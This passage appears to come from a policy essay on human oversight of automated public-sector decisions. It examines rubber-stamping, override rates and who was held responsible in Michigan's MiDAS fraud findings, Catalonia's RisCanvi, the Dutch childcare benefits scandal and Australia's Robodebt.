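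Another 15 per cent of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. Workload could explain these, since an investigator with more time might have done the same the first time. It explains the averaging cases less well, because averaging was agency practice and a less busy investigator could have followed it too. The two causes are hard to separate, though, since the alternative to averaging was to get weekly figures from employers, who often did not cooperate. Later reviewers had the same trouble and reversed averaged findings unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown, so they may have cleared some people who had hidden work.

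### The staff who noticed

In Michigan, unlike in Australia, staff warnings seem to have stopped the software, MiDAS, fairly quickly. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who ran the agency from April 2014, turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. By then MiDAS had been running for 22 months. Her reason for turning them off comes from her side's account in a lawsuit, as described in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

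Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the policy unit, testified that he had also recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The court could not tell if he had given it to Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. Geskey admitted that he had never reviewed the legality of spreading income. He and Clay Tierney, who led the MiDAS project, had looked into a complaint that the agency tended to treat every overpayment as fraud, and Tierney testified that they found no such tendency. That finding is hard to reconcile with the later review, in which most reversals concerned people who had been overpaid without intending fraud.

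Officials at later stages had almost no means of checking the findings. Debra Singleton ran the unit that collected overpayments, but she had no power to stop a collection. MiDAS sent the monthly notices and intercepted tax refunds automatically. If a caller wanted to dispute the finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy did not allow transfers between the two numbers.

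The agency turned the feature off without conceding the legal point. In September 2015 a Department of Labor official told Moffett-Massey that every fraud finding needed a complete investigation and could not be made by an automated system. She replied that her staff had spent countless hours on the manuals and found no such limit. The department formally found a violation that November.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that trained staff had made all fraud findings since August 2015. Some people who dealt with the agency doubted this. Michigan Public (2016) quoted John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group, as saying the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases". These accounts could both be true if officials approved each flag in seconds. In February 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to put its new practices into a binding agreement,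 according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

### Bauserman, Cahoo and who paid

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes the case of Grant Bauserman, who collected unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of misleading it and demanded US$19,910. He protested in time through the agency's website. The protest went to the state's hearing system, which sent it back to the agency, and in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund anyway. On 30 September it finally reviewed what he had submitted, declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money. The human check Bauserman had asked for corrected the error, but it took almost ten months and came after the agency had taken his refund.

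Bauserman and others sued in 2015, arguing that the agency had taken their property without proper notice or a hearing. The state twice tried to end the case. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that the time limit for suing ran from the day someone first lost property. This saved Bauserman's claim but excluded everyone from whom the agency had first collected money before 9 March 2015, when MiDAS had been running for 17 months. In 2022 the court ruled, by four votes to three, that people could claim damages from the state for violations of the state constitution. Two of the dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right. The third would have kept an older test that weighed several factors, and would have refused damages in this case.

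The parties settled for US$20 million in October 2022 (State of Michigan, 2022), and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people were to share the money, an average of less than US$6,700 each. The judge called it a "100 percent settlement or better" for those the lawyers could represent, according to *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), from the political news service MIRS. The group was small compared with the roughly 44,100 reversed findings, although many of the others had lost little or no money. In the May 2017 count, the agency owed a refund in only 13 per cent of reversed cases.

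The US$20 million was public money that the legislature had set aside in September 2022. Separately, after its own review, the agency refunded US$20.8 million from the unemployment trust fund and the penalty and interest fund, so penalties collected from some claimants helped repay others.

The second lawsuit, Cahoo, named three contractors and 19 members of staff. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit let the main claim go ahead. Two years later, the trial judge dismissed it against Singleton and two other managers, who had not shaped the questionnaires or notices. Elish's theory would predict blame for people like Singleton, who was close to the harm and controlled little of it. The plaintiffs did sue her, but the court looked for responsibility higher up.

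In June 2023 the appeals court ruled that Moffett-Massey and Geskey had qualified immunity, which protects US officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. The judge had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and the evidence showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money. No earlier ruling had established that such notices were inadequate, and the court expressly left open whether they were. Claims against two contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, were still pending.

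Moffett-Massey had lost her post in January 2017, when the state moved her to "special projects", according to the Associated Press (2017).

### What a low override rate can hide

Suppose three offices each receive 1,000 automated determinations and change 20 of them. All three have an override rate of 2 per cent.

| | Errors in the software's output | What officials changed | Wrong results at the end | Errors in 100 approved files picked at random |
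|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 20 | 20 errors | 0 | 0 |
| Office B | 200 | 20 errors | 180 | about 18 |
| Office C | 20 | 20 correct results | 40 | about 2 |

Office A checks perfectly, Office B misses nine errors in ten, and Office C's officials would have done less harm by rubber-stamping everything. The offices differ only in the last column, and filling it in means paying someone to redo a sample of approved files from scratch. Michigan did this for fraud findings in its review, but only after the software had been off for a year or more.

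For about 15 years, Catalonia's prison service has used RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend, in decisions on temporary release and parole. Staff make the decision, but in most cases they seem to accept the tool's rating by default, according to the Eticas Foundation's *RisCanvi*.

The tool is far from accurate. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* cites a 2014 official report that gives a sensitivity of 77 per cent and a specificity of 57 per cent. This means the tool had rated 77 per cent of reoffenders as medium or high risk and 57 per cent of non-reoffenders as low risk. AlgorithmWatch and Eticas both seem to misread these figures. AlgorithmWatch takes the sensitivity to mean that 77 of every 100 people rated risky reoffended, and Eticas says that 42.7 per cent of those rated risky did not. But 42.7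 is almost exactly 100 minus the specificity of 57, so it is probably the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rated as risky.

If one prisoner in ten would reoffend, the tool would rightly flag 77 of every 1,000 prisoners and wrongly flag 387. More than four in five of those flagged would not reoffend, but staff who accepted every rating would treat them all as dangerous.

That is a strong reason to override the tool only if the official can tell which 387 they are. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, says it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If so, staff who overrode it more often might keep more harmless people in prison. Under the earlier condition for worthwhile checking, the error rate would be high but a check would be unlikely to reveal the error. However, he is describing his own group's research, and average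 accuracy doesn't rule out cases where an officer has information that the tool lacks.

The Spanish article *El Estado algorítmico* ("The Algorithmic State") is much more pessimistic. It examines RisCanvi and VioGén, a Spanish police tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, and concludes that the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act does not work in practice. It relies on legal sources, technical assessments and institutional documents. These can show that the rules leave room for rubber-stamping, but showing that an officer agreed with a rating without thinking about it would require looking at the case files.

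In Poland, the rules may have kept overrides rare. From 2014 to 2019, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that 2 per cent were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. It also reports that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. In many cases the profile kept people from getting particular kinds of help, and some tried to game it. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the law said that there would be three profiles but did not set out how the tool assigned them. A clerk who thought a profile was wrong therefore had little basis for challenging it, even with a light caseload. Policy-makers had also promoted the tool as a way to make decisions uniform, which overrides would have undermined.

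### When rejecting costs more than accepting

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what immigration officials should do next about a person. An official accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International argues that rejecting takes much more work than accepting, and that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. It asks what would stop officials facing targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping the recommendations.

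Under the earlier condition, requiring a form for every rejection could stop an official from checking outputs at all. Suppose one output in ten contains an error that a check would reveal, catching it is worth 25 points to the official, and each check takes 2 points of effort. Checking brings in 2.5 points on average, so it is worth doing. If the form takes another 6 points of effort, catching an error is worth only 19 points, and the average falls to 1.9, less than the effort of a check. The official then stops checking altogether, even though only one case in ten would need the form.

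If officials also had to fill in a form each time they accepted an output, the 6 points would apply to both accepting and overruling, and checking would be worthwhile again. This works only if the form requires a specific reason. If officials can paste the same sentence into every acceptance, accepting will again take less effort than overruling.

The Home Office's answer appears in a decision by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The department said that IPIC only makes recommendations, that a member of staff considers each one, and that there were no targets for how many to accept or reject. This does not fully answer Privacy International's complaint, which is about casework targets in general. An office without accept or reject targets can still require a set number of cases a day, and accepting recommendations is the quickest way to reach that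 number. Neither side's evidence includes an override rate. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, made in August 2025, lists the tool's manuals and training guide as attachments.

Asking officials to explain a rejection may be reasonable, because it gives managers a record of the tool's errors and discourages rejections made out of laziness or prejudice. But MiDAS created a similar imbalance for claimants, because a fraud finding needed no action from anyone, while stopping one required a protest within 30 days.

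### Experiments on deference

Three experiments published in 2023 tested whether people trust computers too much. If officials naturally do, workload is a secondary issue. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Those told it came from an algorithm did not follow it more, which is evidence against automation bias.

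The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The paper calls this selective adherence. Participants in both experiments were ordinary citizens, who can make such decisions in this setting.

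The third experiment used 1,345 Dutch civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. Again there was no sign of automation bias, but this time there was no selective adherence either. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, though officials also had good reason to present themselves well in a survey so soon after the scandal.

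These results are weaker evidence about rubber-stamping than they seem. The comparison was between algorithmic and human advice, so participants who deferred heavily to both would have shown no automation bias. The officials Lipsky described, who accepted a colleague's judgment to save themselves the effort of making their own, would also have shown none.

In another experiment, *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The experiment's 2 × 2 design varied whether the recommendation matched the officer's professional intuition and whether the system gave an explanation. Officers trusted and followed advice that matched their intuition, but explanations had no effect on their trust.

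The officers in the experiment did not follow the computer blindly, so they might catch errors that clash with their experience. But an official who already believes that most claimants at a suspect agency are cheating would see nothing odd in a false fraud flag, and the experiment suggests that an explanation wouldn't make them trust it any less. Dutch benefits reviewers did need reasons to notice that citizenship had raised the score, but the experiment measured trust in recommendations and did not test whether an explanation would help someone spot a discriminatory rule.

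Neither set of experiments supports the workload explanation, because neither varied workload. The participants had no queue of files, no quota and no supervisor counting closures. The results do weaken the rival explanation, that officials defer simply because the advice comes from a machine, so more of the deference may be due to time pressure, targets and authority.

An agency could test this directly without much difficulty. It could plant files with known errors in the ordinary queue, give some reviewers three minutes per file and others 45, and vary whether a rejection needs a written reason. If the reviewers with 45 minutes missed as many errors as the rest, hiring more staff would not solve the problem.

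## Who was held responsible in the Netherlands, 2019–2026

For years the Dutch state held only the parents responsible. In 2010 Gerda Deceuninck claimed 30 minutes too much childcare to make up for a week in which she had claimed too little. According to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, the tax office called this fraud, stopped all her benefits and ordered her and her husband to repay €1,500 a month, more than she earned. Penalties raised the debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities placed their two daughters in a foster home. The girls had still not come home when parliament's second inquiry reported in February 2024.

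### Who resigned, and over what

Politicians began to face consequences in December 2019. The table covers the six whom parents later reported for criminal offences. Most of it comes from *Aangifte tegen bewindspersonen in de Toeslagenaffaire*, an advisory report by Silvis, the procurator general at the Supreme Court.

| Politician | Post during the affair | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Menno Snel | State secretary for finance, 2017–2019 | Resigned on 18 December 2019 |
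| Lodewijk Asscher | Minister of social affairs, 2012–2017 | Stepped down as Labour leader on 14 January 2021 |
| Eric Wiebes | State secretary for finance, 2014–2017 | Resigned as economics minister on 15 January 2021 |
| Tamara van Ark | State secretary for social affairs, 2017–2020 | Stayed on as caretaker minister for medical care |
| Wopke Hoekstra | Finance minister from 2017 | Stayed on as caretaker and led his party into the March 2021 election |
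| Mark Rutte | Prime minister from 2010 | Resigned with his cabinet on 15 January 2021 and formed a new one a year later |

Snel took office more than three years after benefits were stopped in the CAF 11 case, and he resigned mainly over how his ministry had handled victims' requests to see their files. Frans Weekers, under whom the benefits department got its savings target, had left office in 2014, so he had no cabinet post to resign from. Who resigned therefore depended more on who was in office when the affair was exposed than on who had made the harmful decisions.

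The cabinet resigned two months before an election and stayed on as caretaker to manage the pandemic. Atlantic Sentinel's *Dutch Government Falls Over Child Benefits Scandal* (2021) called the resignation "largely symbolic". After the election the same four parties formed another coalition under Rutte, who remained prime minister until July 2024. The election can be read as only a partial judgment of Rutte's responsibility, because voters knew about the affair but were deciding many other questions too. They also had no power to dismiss officials.

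### The ministry reports its own tax service

In May 2020 two state secretaries for finance, Alexandra van Huffelen and Hans Vijlbrief, reported the tax service to prosecutors. Their ministry had maintained there was nothing to report, but Parliament forced it to get a second opinion. The outside lawyers found grounds to suspect crimes, so Dutch law obliged the ministry to file a complaint.

The complaint alleged discrimination in the exercise of an office and *knevelarij* between 2013 and 2017. *Knevelarij* is a form of extortion in which an official demands or withholds money as owed to a public fund while knowing that it is not owed. It carries up to six years in prison.

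On 7 January 2021 the prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation. According to the Openbaar Ministerie's *Beslissing op uw aangifte van 19 mei 2020* (2021), stopping a benefit could not be extortion, because the state was withholding money, not claiming that parents owed any. Reclaiming benefit came closer to the definition, but the official had to know that the parent did not owe the money. Until October 2019 the Council of State held that parents did owe it, and overturned the rulings of lower courts that disagreed.

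The prosecutors also considered a third offence, coercion by abuse of authority, which requires an official to exceed their powers on purpose. The department had stopped payments partly because its computer system had no option to suspend them, and officials seemed to have believed that stopping them was allowed. The warning that 20 per cent of the parents might be innocent showed that managers expected to harm some people, but the prosecutors did not think it showed that the managers knew they were breaking the law.

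Extortion and coercion both depend on what the official knew or intended. An official who approves stopping a benefit or demanding repayment without reading the file knows very little about the case, so these offences hardly apply to rubber-stamping.

The prosecutors' argument on discrimination is weaker. They accepted that searching the database for Ghanaian, Romanian or Bulgarian applicants was an indirect distinction by race. But they held that it affected only who was likely to be checked, and that officials then judged everyone's entitlement by the same standard. In the Bulgarian case, officials picked 246 people from a list of 363, using criteria the prosecutors could not establish, and demanded documents from them. They stopped payments in 77 of the 246 cases (31 per cent). Under the all-or-nothing rule, almost any family could lose its benefit after a strict check, so a higher chance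 of being checked also made a family more likely to lose the money.

### Why the state cannot be prosecuted

The prosecutors also cited immunity from prosecution, which would have applied even if they had suspected a crime. In 1994 the Supreme Court ended a case against the Dutch state over kerosene pollution at an air base. It reasoned that the state acts in the general interest and that ministers answer for it to parliament, so a criminal court should not judge it. In 1996 it held that officials who direct a forbidden act share this immunity if they were carrying out a task the law gave to their public body. In 2012 the appeal court in The Hague extended the immunity to officials who had understated the asbestos on board a ship, because they believed they were serving the general interest and had gained nothing themselves. A bill to abolish the immunity of public bodies failed in the Senate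 in 2015.

In the benefits affair, this immunity protects nearly everyone. An official who passed on a wrong demand to meet the department's target was doing the department's work and did not profit personally. The prosecutors did not have the thousands of individual files and saw no reason to request them. They said immunity would remain their starting point if new facts came to light.

The finance ministry, which had filed the complaint, was content with the decision not to prosecute. Its top civil servant told staff the same day that he was glad there was a decision, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Nieuwsbrief reactie SG Financiën op besluit OM* (2021). In an internal note to ministers, *Samenvatting beslissing OM om geen strafvervolging in te stellen*, the ministry's lawyers called the prosecutors' reasoning solid and advised against challenging it in court, warning that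 a challenge would look to employees like a political witch hunt.

Some of those affected challenged the decision not to prosecute. On 13 July 2022 the appeal court in The Hague found a reasonable suspicion that the tax office had committed discrimination between November 2013 and 2019, when it kept a register of suspected fraudsters known as FSV. Van Rij and De Vries (2022) reported the ruling to parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën*. The court disagreed with the prosecutors about the crime but agreed that the tax office was immune, and it rejected the complaint. Any offences before 2016 were also too old to prosecute, and no further appeal was possible. According to Taxence, a Dutch tax news site, the court held that the tax office had violated basic principles of the rule of law, but that even this was not enough to lift its immunity. MPs later asked why police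 officers could face prosecution for wrongful violence on duty when tax officials could not.

In January 2021 a lawyer acting for 20 parents filed a criminal complaint against five current and former ministers and state secretaries. In February he added Rutte to the accused and another 67 people to the complainants. Silvis concluded that ministers do not share the state's immunity for the specific offence of failing to carry out the law, whether deliberately or through gross negligence. But he found no basis for an investigation, because ministers could hardly have known that the department's decisions were unlawful while the highest administrative court was approving them, and because many of the events were too old. Testimony to a parliamentary inquiry also can't be used as evidence in a criminal trial, a rule Parliament made so that witnesses would speak freely. This ruled out most of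 what the public knew about the ministers' conduct.

Only the government or the Tweede Kamer can order the prosecution of a minister. Silvis wrote in a footnote that it was hard to imagine how a cabinet would deliberate on prosecuting many of its own members.

A new complaint followed in August 2026, after reports of a "data vault" holding tens of millions of documents about the affair. Dagblad010's *Gedupeerde ouders en ondernemers doen aangifte vanwege datakluis* (2026) reports that a lawyer for hundreds of parents and business owners accused officials of withholding or embezzling evidence, an offence with a maximum sentence of four and a half years. Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo advising compensation and is now state secretary for the recovery operation, joined a colleague in expressing regret that they had not told parliament sooner. Immunity would be harder to argue here if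 someone had hidden documents to protect their own position, because the prosecutors' exception covers officials who act in their own interest.

### A fine from one part of the state to another

The data protection authority could impose penalties without going through a criminal court. In December 2021 it fined the tax office €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including in its risk classification model. In April 2022 it fined the office another €3.7 million over the FSV register. It formally addressed both fines to the finance minister, who is legally responsible for the tax office's data.

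The privacy fines came to €6.45 million in total, about a quarter of what the benefits department had to recover each year under its business case. Dutch privacy fines go to the treasury, which the finance ministry runs, so the money moved from one public budget to another. No official or minister paid anything. Such a fine serves mainly as a formal finding by an independent body that the law was broken, which the criminal route did not produce. It can also embarrass an organisation into changing, but it does little to change what an individual official gains or loses by checking a file.

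### Everyone's fault

Both parliamentary committees blamed all three branches of the state. The 2020 committee said that lawmakers passed rules with no room for individual circumstances, the finance ministry ran the benefit as a mass process, and the administrative courts upheld harsher treatment than the law required. It also said that too few people at the top saw how serious the problem was and took responsibility for the whole. It accepted none of the reasons it listed for the delay, such as responsibilities split between ministries and fear of legal or financial consequences, as an excuse. The 2024 inquiry, which also blamed MPs and journalists, recommended making the government legally accountable for discriminatory acts, which would close part of the gap that the appeal court had found.

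The Council of State apologised to parents in 2021, according to DutchNews.nl. Its judges reviewed their own conduct that year and concluded that they had kept to the strict line for too long and should have changed course earlier. Silvis was more forgiving, writing that the 2020 committee's criticism did not do justice to the legal dilemma the judges had faced.

The committees' account of the causes is convincing. A hardship clause in 2005, a milder reading of the law in 2009 or a different ruling in 2011 would each have spared many families, and the people who could have made these changes worked in different institutions. A report that blamed a few managers would have omitted the role of the law and the courts.

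Janet Ramesar, a victim who became a councillor in The Hague, took the other view. She told the newspaper NRC that people had filed complaints against ministers and civil servants, "but in the end nothing happened". Each institution could point to another, which is Thompson's problem of many hands. Officials could cite the courts, the courts could cite the law, and the prosecutors could say that the state answers to parliament, which was itself among those at fault. Silvis argued against prosecution on the grounds that the affair had come about through strict rules and a strong focus on fraud, not because one minister had neglected his duty.

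Both judgements can be right, because what caused the harm is a different question from who could have stopped it at a given moment. Often a few people could have stopped it. In February 2014 a handful of managers heard the 80/20 warning and carried on, and in March 2017 a management team discussed Palmen's memo and did the opposite of what it advised. The committees recorded these meetings and named many of the people in them, but had no power to punish anyone.

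Frontline officials are almost absent from the record. The ministry's complaint named nobody, the 2020 committee's brief excluded junior staff, and the prosecutors never collected the files that would have shown who signed what. In May 2020 RTL Nieuws reported that five civil servants had been suspended during the investigation (DutchNews, 2020). RTL also reported that officials at the centre of the affair had been guaranteed they would not be disciplined if they cooperated with an internal inquiry (DutchNews, *Civil servants ‘promised immunity from disciplinary action’ over childcare scandal*, 2020).

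Before the scandal was exposed, the blame fell on the parents, and afterwards it fell on politicians and "the system". The reviewers closest to the decisions did not take the blame, at least in public, contrary to what Elish's theory would have predicted.

### Paying first and checking later

The government then had to identify the victims, and again had to choose between speed and scrutiny. On 22 December 2020, five days after the first committee's report, the cabinet decided that every affected parent should receive €30,000 as soon as possible. An official would apply a light test to see if the parent qualified, and a full assessment would follow later.

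The government originally expected several thousand victims, but 44,000 people received compensation. According to the NRC investigation of June 2026, at least 20,000 of them may have got it without good reason. NL Times's summary says the government treated parents as victims of bias if the tax office had stopped their benefit without first writing to them, because this gave them no chance to prove their claim. Officials warned from the start that the department had records of letters to many of these parents. According to NRC's sources, the responsible state secretaries knew about the records but blocked their use, and senior officials and politicians feared being accused of treating citizens unfairly again.

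At €30,000 each, 20,000 payments come to at least €600 million. The total is probably higher, since some families received far more. In July 2026 Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026) reported on a family that had received almost €700,000. A district court found that "with today's knowledge" they had not been victims.

The ministry did not expressly deny NRC's findings. It said nobody could reach a well-founded conclusion about the number without reassessing every file. It explained that many people had assumed at the start that the letter records were incomplete, so the government had chosen to believe parents who said they had received no letter.

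In 2020 this was a reasonable choice, because the ministry had a poor record of keeping and disclosing documents and had already done great harm by trusting its own files over the word of parents. The choice became harder to defend as the warnings accumulated. In 2026 the government's audit service confirmed that the letter records were accurate, but they only show that the department sent letters. A parent who got one might still have lost a whole year's benefit over a missing signature, so the figure of 20,000 depends on the test NRC's sources applied.

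This was rubber-stamping in the parents' favour, and workload explains little of it. Officials had found the likely errors and knew which records would reveal them, but they were not allowed to look. The politicians in charge could expect only delay and bad headlines from catching a wrong payment, much as the department could once expect only a missed target from cancelling a wrong debt. The consequences were very different, however, because a wrong approval used public money and did not put a family at risk of losing its home.

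Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the ignored warnings also caused delays for people whom the state really had wronged. The cabinet does not plan to reclaim any money or find out how much it paid wrongly, and parents who were paid wrongly can still apply for additional damages. Reclaiming the money would mean sending thousands of families sudden demands for €30,000 or more, which is how the affair began. But leaving these families eligible for more keeps them in the same queue as other claimants. In September 2026 the MP Simon Ceulemans tabled a motion that cited the audit and called for a stop to all payments that officials had not first checked against the letter records (*Motie van het lid Ceulemans over per direct stoppen met financiële compensatie*, 2026).

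The backlog is now in the final stage, where parents claim for damage beyond the standard sum. 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026) reports that the government had finished nearly all the full assessments by the end of 2025. Four in five parents then choose to have their damage assessed by SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, where they can tell their story in person. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that SGH completes about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675 for every eligible parent to have an offer by the end of 2027. That target implies roughly 10,000 cases in 15 months, but at the current pace they would take until the middle of 2029. Parents who use the ministry's own online desk can get an offer within a month, but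 few want to deal with the ministry again.

In July 2026 the district court for the central Netherlands was still ordering the benefits service to pay penalties for late decisions, although the Council of State had stopped imposing them, according to Blik op nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie*.

The state's liability may also be widening. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held it liable for harm to the children of one victim, from whom the tax office had reclaimed large sums over eight years. *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* (Blik op nieuws) reports the court's reasoning that the benefit rules protect the parent who applies, so breaking them does not automatically create a duty to the children. But the court found that the family's severe financial distress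 was foreseeable and that the state should have weighed the children's interests. It stressed that the case was exceptional and urged the two sides to settle, but has not yet set an amount. Eight days later three MPs from different parties questioned the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). The cabinet had already announced that it would apologise in January 2027 to the children taken from their homes.

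## Who was held responsible for Robodebt, 2019–2026

Two court settlements have compensated Robodebt's victims, but neither required a judge to decide who was at fault. In November 2020, shortly before the recipients' class action was due to go to trial, the government agreed to pay A$112 million. It also cancelled the averaged debts and agreed to repay what it had collected. Divided among the roughly 381,000 people who had paid, the A$112 million came to less than A$300 each before legal costs.

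Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved this settlement in June 2021. He thought ministers and senior public servants should have known that averaged tax data was an unreliable basis for debts, but he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes his remark that one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy as the explanation.

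The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme then found far more evidence of what officials had known. It reports that the government gave it over 958,000 documents and that it questioned 115 witnesses. The recipients' lawyers appealed against the first settlement, which had not taken this evidence into account, and in 2025 the government agreed to a second one. Justice Jonathan Beach approved it on 23 June 2026, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), which puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This total matches the sum of the following items.

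| Item | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Averaged debts cancelled or refunded | 1,763 |
| First settlement | 112 |
| Second settlement, compensation | 475 |
| Second settlement, legal costs (at most) | 13.5 |
| Second settlement, remainder, for administering the payments | 60 |
| Total | 2,423.5 |

Almost three-quarters of the total is money that recipients never owed. The second settlement pays A$475 million to about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each, so most of the roughly 433,000 people with averaged debts will get nothing from it. The claimants who represented the group in court receive between A$20,000 and A$25,000 for years of inconvenience.

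In September 2026 the government also prepared a bill to exempt the compensation payouts from tax and income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without an exemption, a payout could have counted as income and reduced the recipient's benefit. The company that financed the class action was in dispute about its own share and went to the appeals court in August, according to Caulfield (2026), *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

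### Four ministers and a sealed chapter

The Royal Commission could not punish anyone, but it could make findings about individuals and refer them to bodies with more power. Its public volumes criticised four former ministers. It found that Scott Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled in 2015, and that Christian Porter, minister for social services from 2015 to 2017, could not rationally have been satisfied that the scheme was legal. It found that Alan Tudge had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, and that Stuart Robert had publicly defended the debts' accuracy with statistics he knew could not be right. WSWS (2026), a socialist news site, quotes the Commission's view that the ministers' response was "to double down, to go on the attack in the media".

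Catherine Holmes, the royal commissioner, put her referrals in an extra chapter and asked the government to keep it sealed so that it would not prejudice later court cases. News reports such as InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) led readers to expect trials. Because the chapter was sealed, the public was not officially told for more than two years who was under investigation or for what.

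In November 2024 the attorney-general, Mark Dreyfus, proposed publishing the royal commission's confidential chapter at the first appropriate opportunity (Dreyfus, in *Robodebt Royal Commission Confidential Chapter*). In March 2026 his successor and two other ministers promised to present it to parliament, now that the investigations were over (Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*). The government released it the next day.

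The chapter named Morrison and five senior public servants for investigation by the National Anti-Corruption Commission. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), it also recommended investigations by the federal police, a legal professional body, the public service commission and heads of departments. All of these investigations had finished by the time the chapter was released. Tudge, Porter and Robert were not among the six, so the public criticism was the main consequence they faced from the Royal Commission's work.

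### Ninety-seven breaches

The first results came from a taskforce that examined whether public servants had broken their code of conduct. It had two independent reviewers, one for employees and one for former department heads. The Australian Public Service Commission explains that the Royal Commission had referred only current employees, because only they could face a sanction. Department heads could refer others whose conduct concerned them, including former staff, and the minister for the public service could refer former department heads. The taskforce received 16 referrals.

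In September 2024 the public service commission announced that 12 of these people had broken the code a total of 97 times. It named Kathryn Campbell, who had 12 breaches, and Renée Leon, who had 13. The other ten, who remained anonymous, had 72 between them.

These breach totals are a poor guide to who did the most harm. Campbell ran Human Services when officials designed and launched the scheme, while Leon inherited it and questioned its legality before she too vouched for it. The number of breaches depends on how many separate acts and omissions the reviewers could document and how they divided these into breaches.

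One of the reviewer's findings against Campbell was that she had personally breached the code by allowing a culture that prevented problems from being scrutinised. The reviewer treated that culture as a department head's responsibility. Accounts of Robodebt often use "culture" to explain why so many people kept quiet, which tends to leave nobody in particular to blame. The reviewer's approach is better, because a department head is one of the few people who can change how the department treats unwelcome news.

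Neither woman was sanctioned, because a department can reprimand, fine, demote or dismiss only its current employees. Leon had lost her post in early 2020, when the government reorganised its departments, and Campbell had resigned in July 2023, shortly after the Royal Commission reported. The taskforce could still publish a finding against them, though this was uncertain for a time because former department heads had argued that the law did not clearly allow such inquiries. Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024, and the amendment also validated the reviews already under way.

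The delay mattered as much as the gap in the law. The announcement came nine years after the scheme began, and people senior enough to design a national programme are often close to the end of their careers. An official who passed on bad news in 2015 faced an angry superior that week, while one who stayed quiet faced at worst a finding many years later that could not affect their pay. The taskforce's sanctions therefore gave senior officials little reason to speak up, compared with the pressure on frontline staff, whose managers could see how many files they had closed that day.

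### The commission that first declined to investigate

The anti-corruption commission received the six referrals on 6 July 2023, five days after it began work. In April 2024 a deputy commissioner decided to take no action on any of them. When the commission announced this in June, it argued that the Royal Commission had already fully explored the conduct and that it was itself unlikely to obtain significant new evidence.

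Members of the public complained to the commission's inspector, an independent official who oversees it. The inspector found that the commissioner, Paul Brereton, had engaged in "officer misconduct". Brereton had declared a conflict of interest concerning one of the six people but had mishandled it through a mistake of law or fact. On the inspector's advice, he handed the matter to Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge. In February 2025 Nettle decided that all six cases raised a possible corruption issue and that an investigation was in the public interest.

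Kylie Kilgour, a deputy commissioner who had not taken part in the original decision, led the investigation from 4 April 2025. Nettle, who had ruled that the investigation should go ahead, became her chief adviser and helped draft the findings. Between August and October, Kilgour heard 39 witnesses over 35 days, including all six people who had been referred.

The prediction about new evidence was half right. The documents that the departments handed over were mostly copies of ones the Royal Commission already had. But two of the six made admissions that they had not made to the Commission, and several others gave accounts that led Kilgour to doubt the Commission's conclusions. This testimony would not have come out if the first decision had stood.

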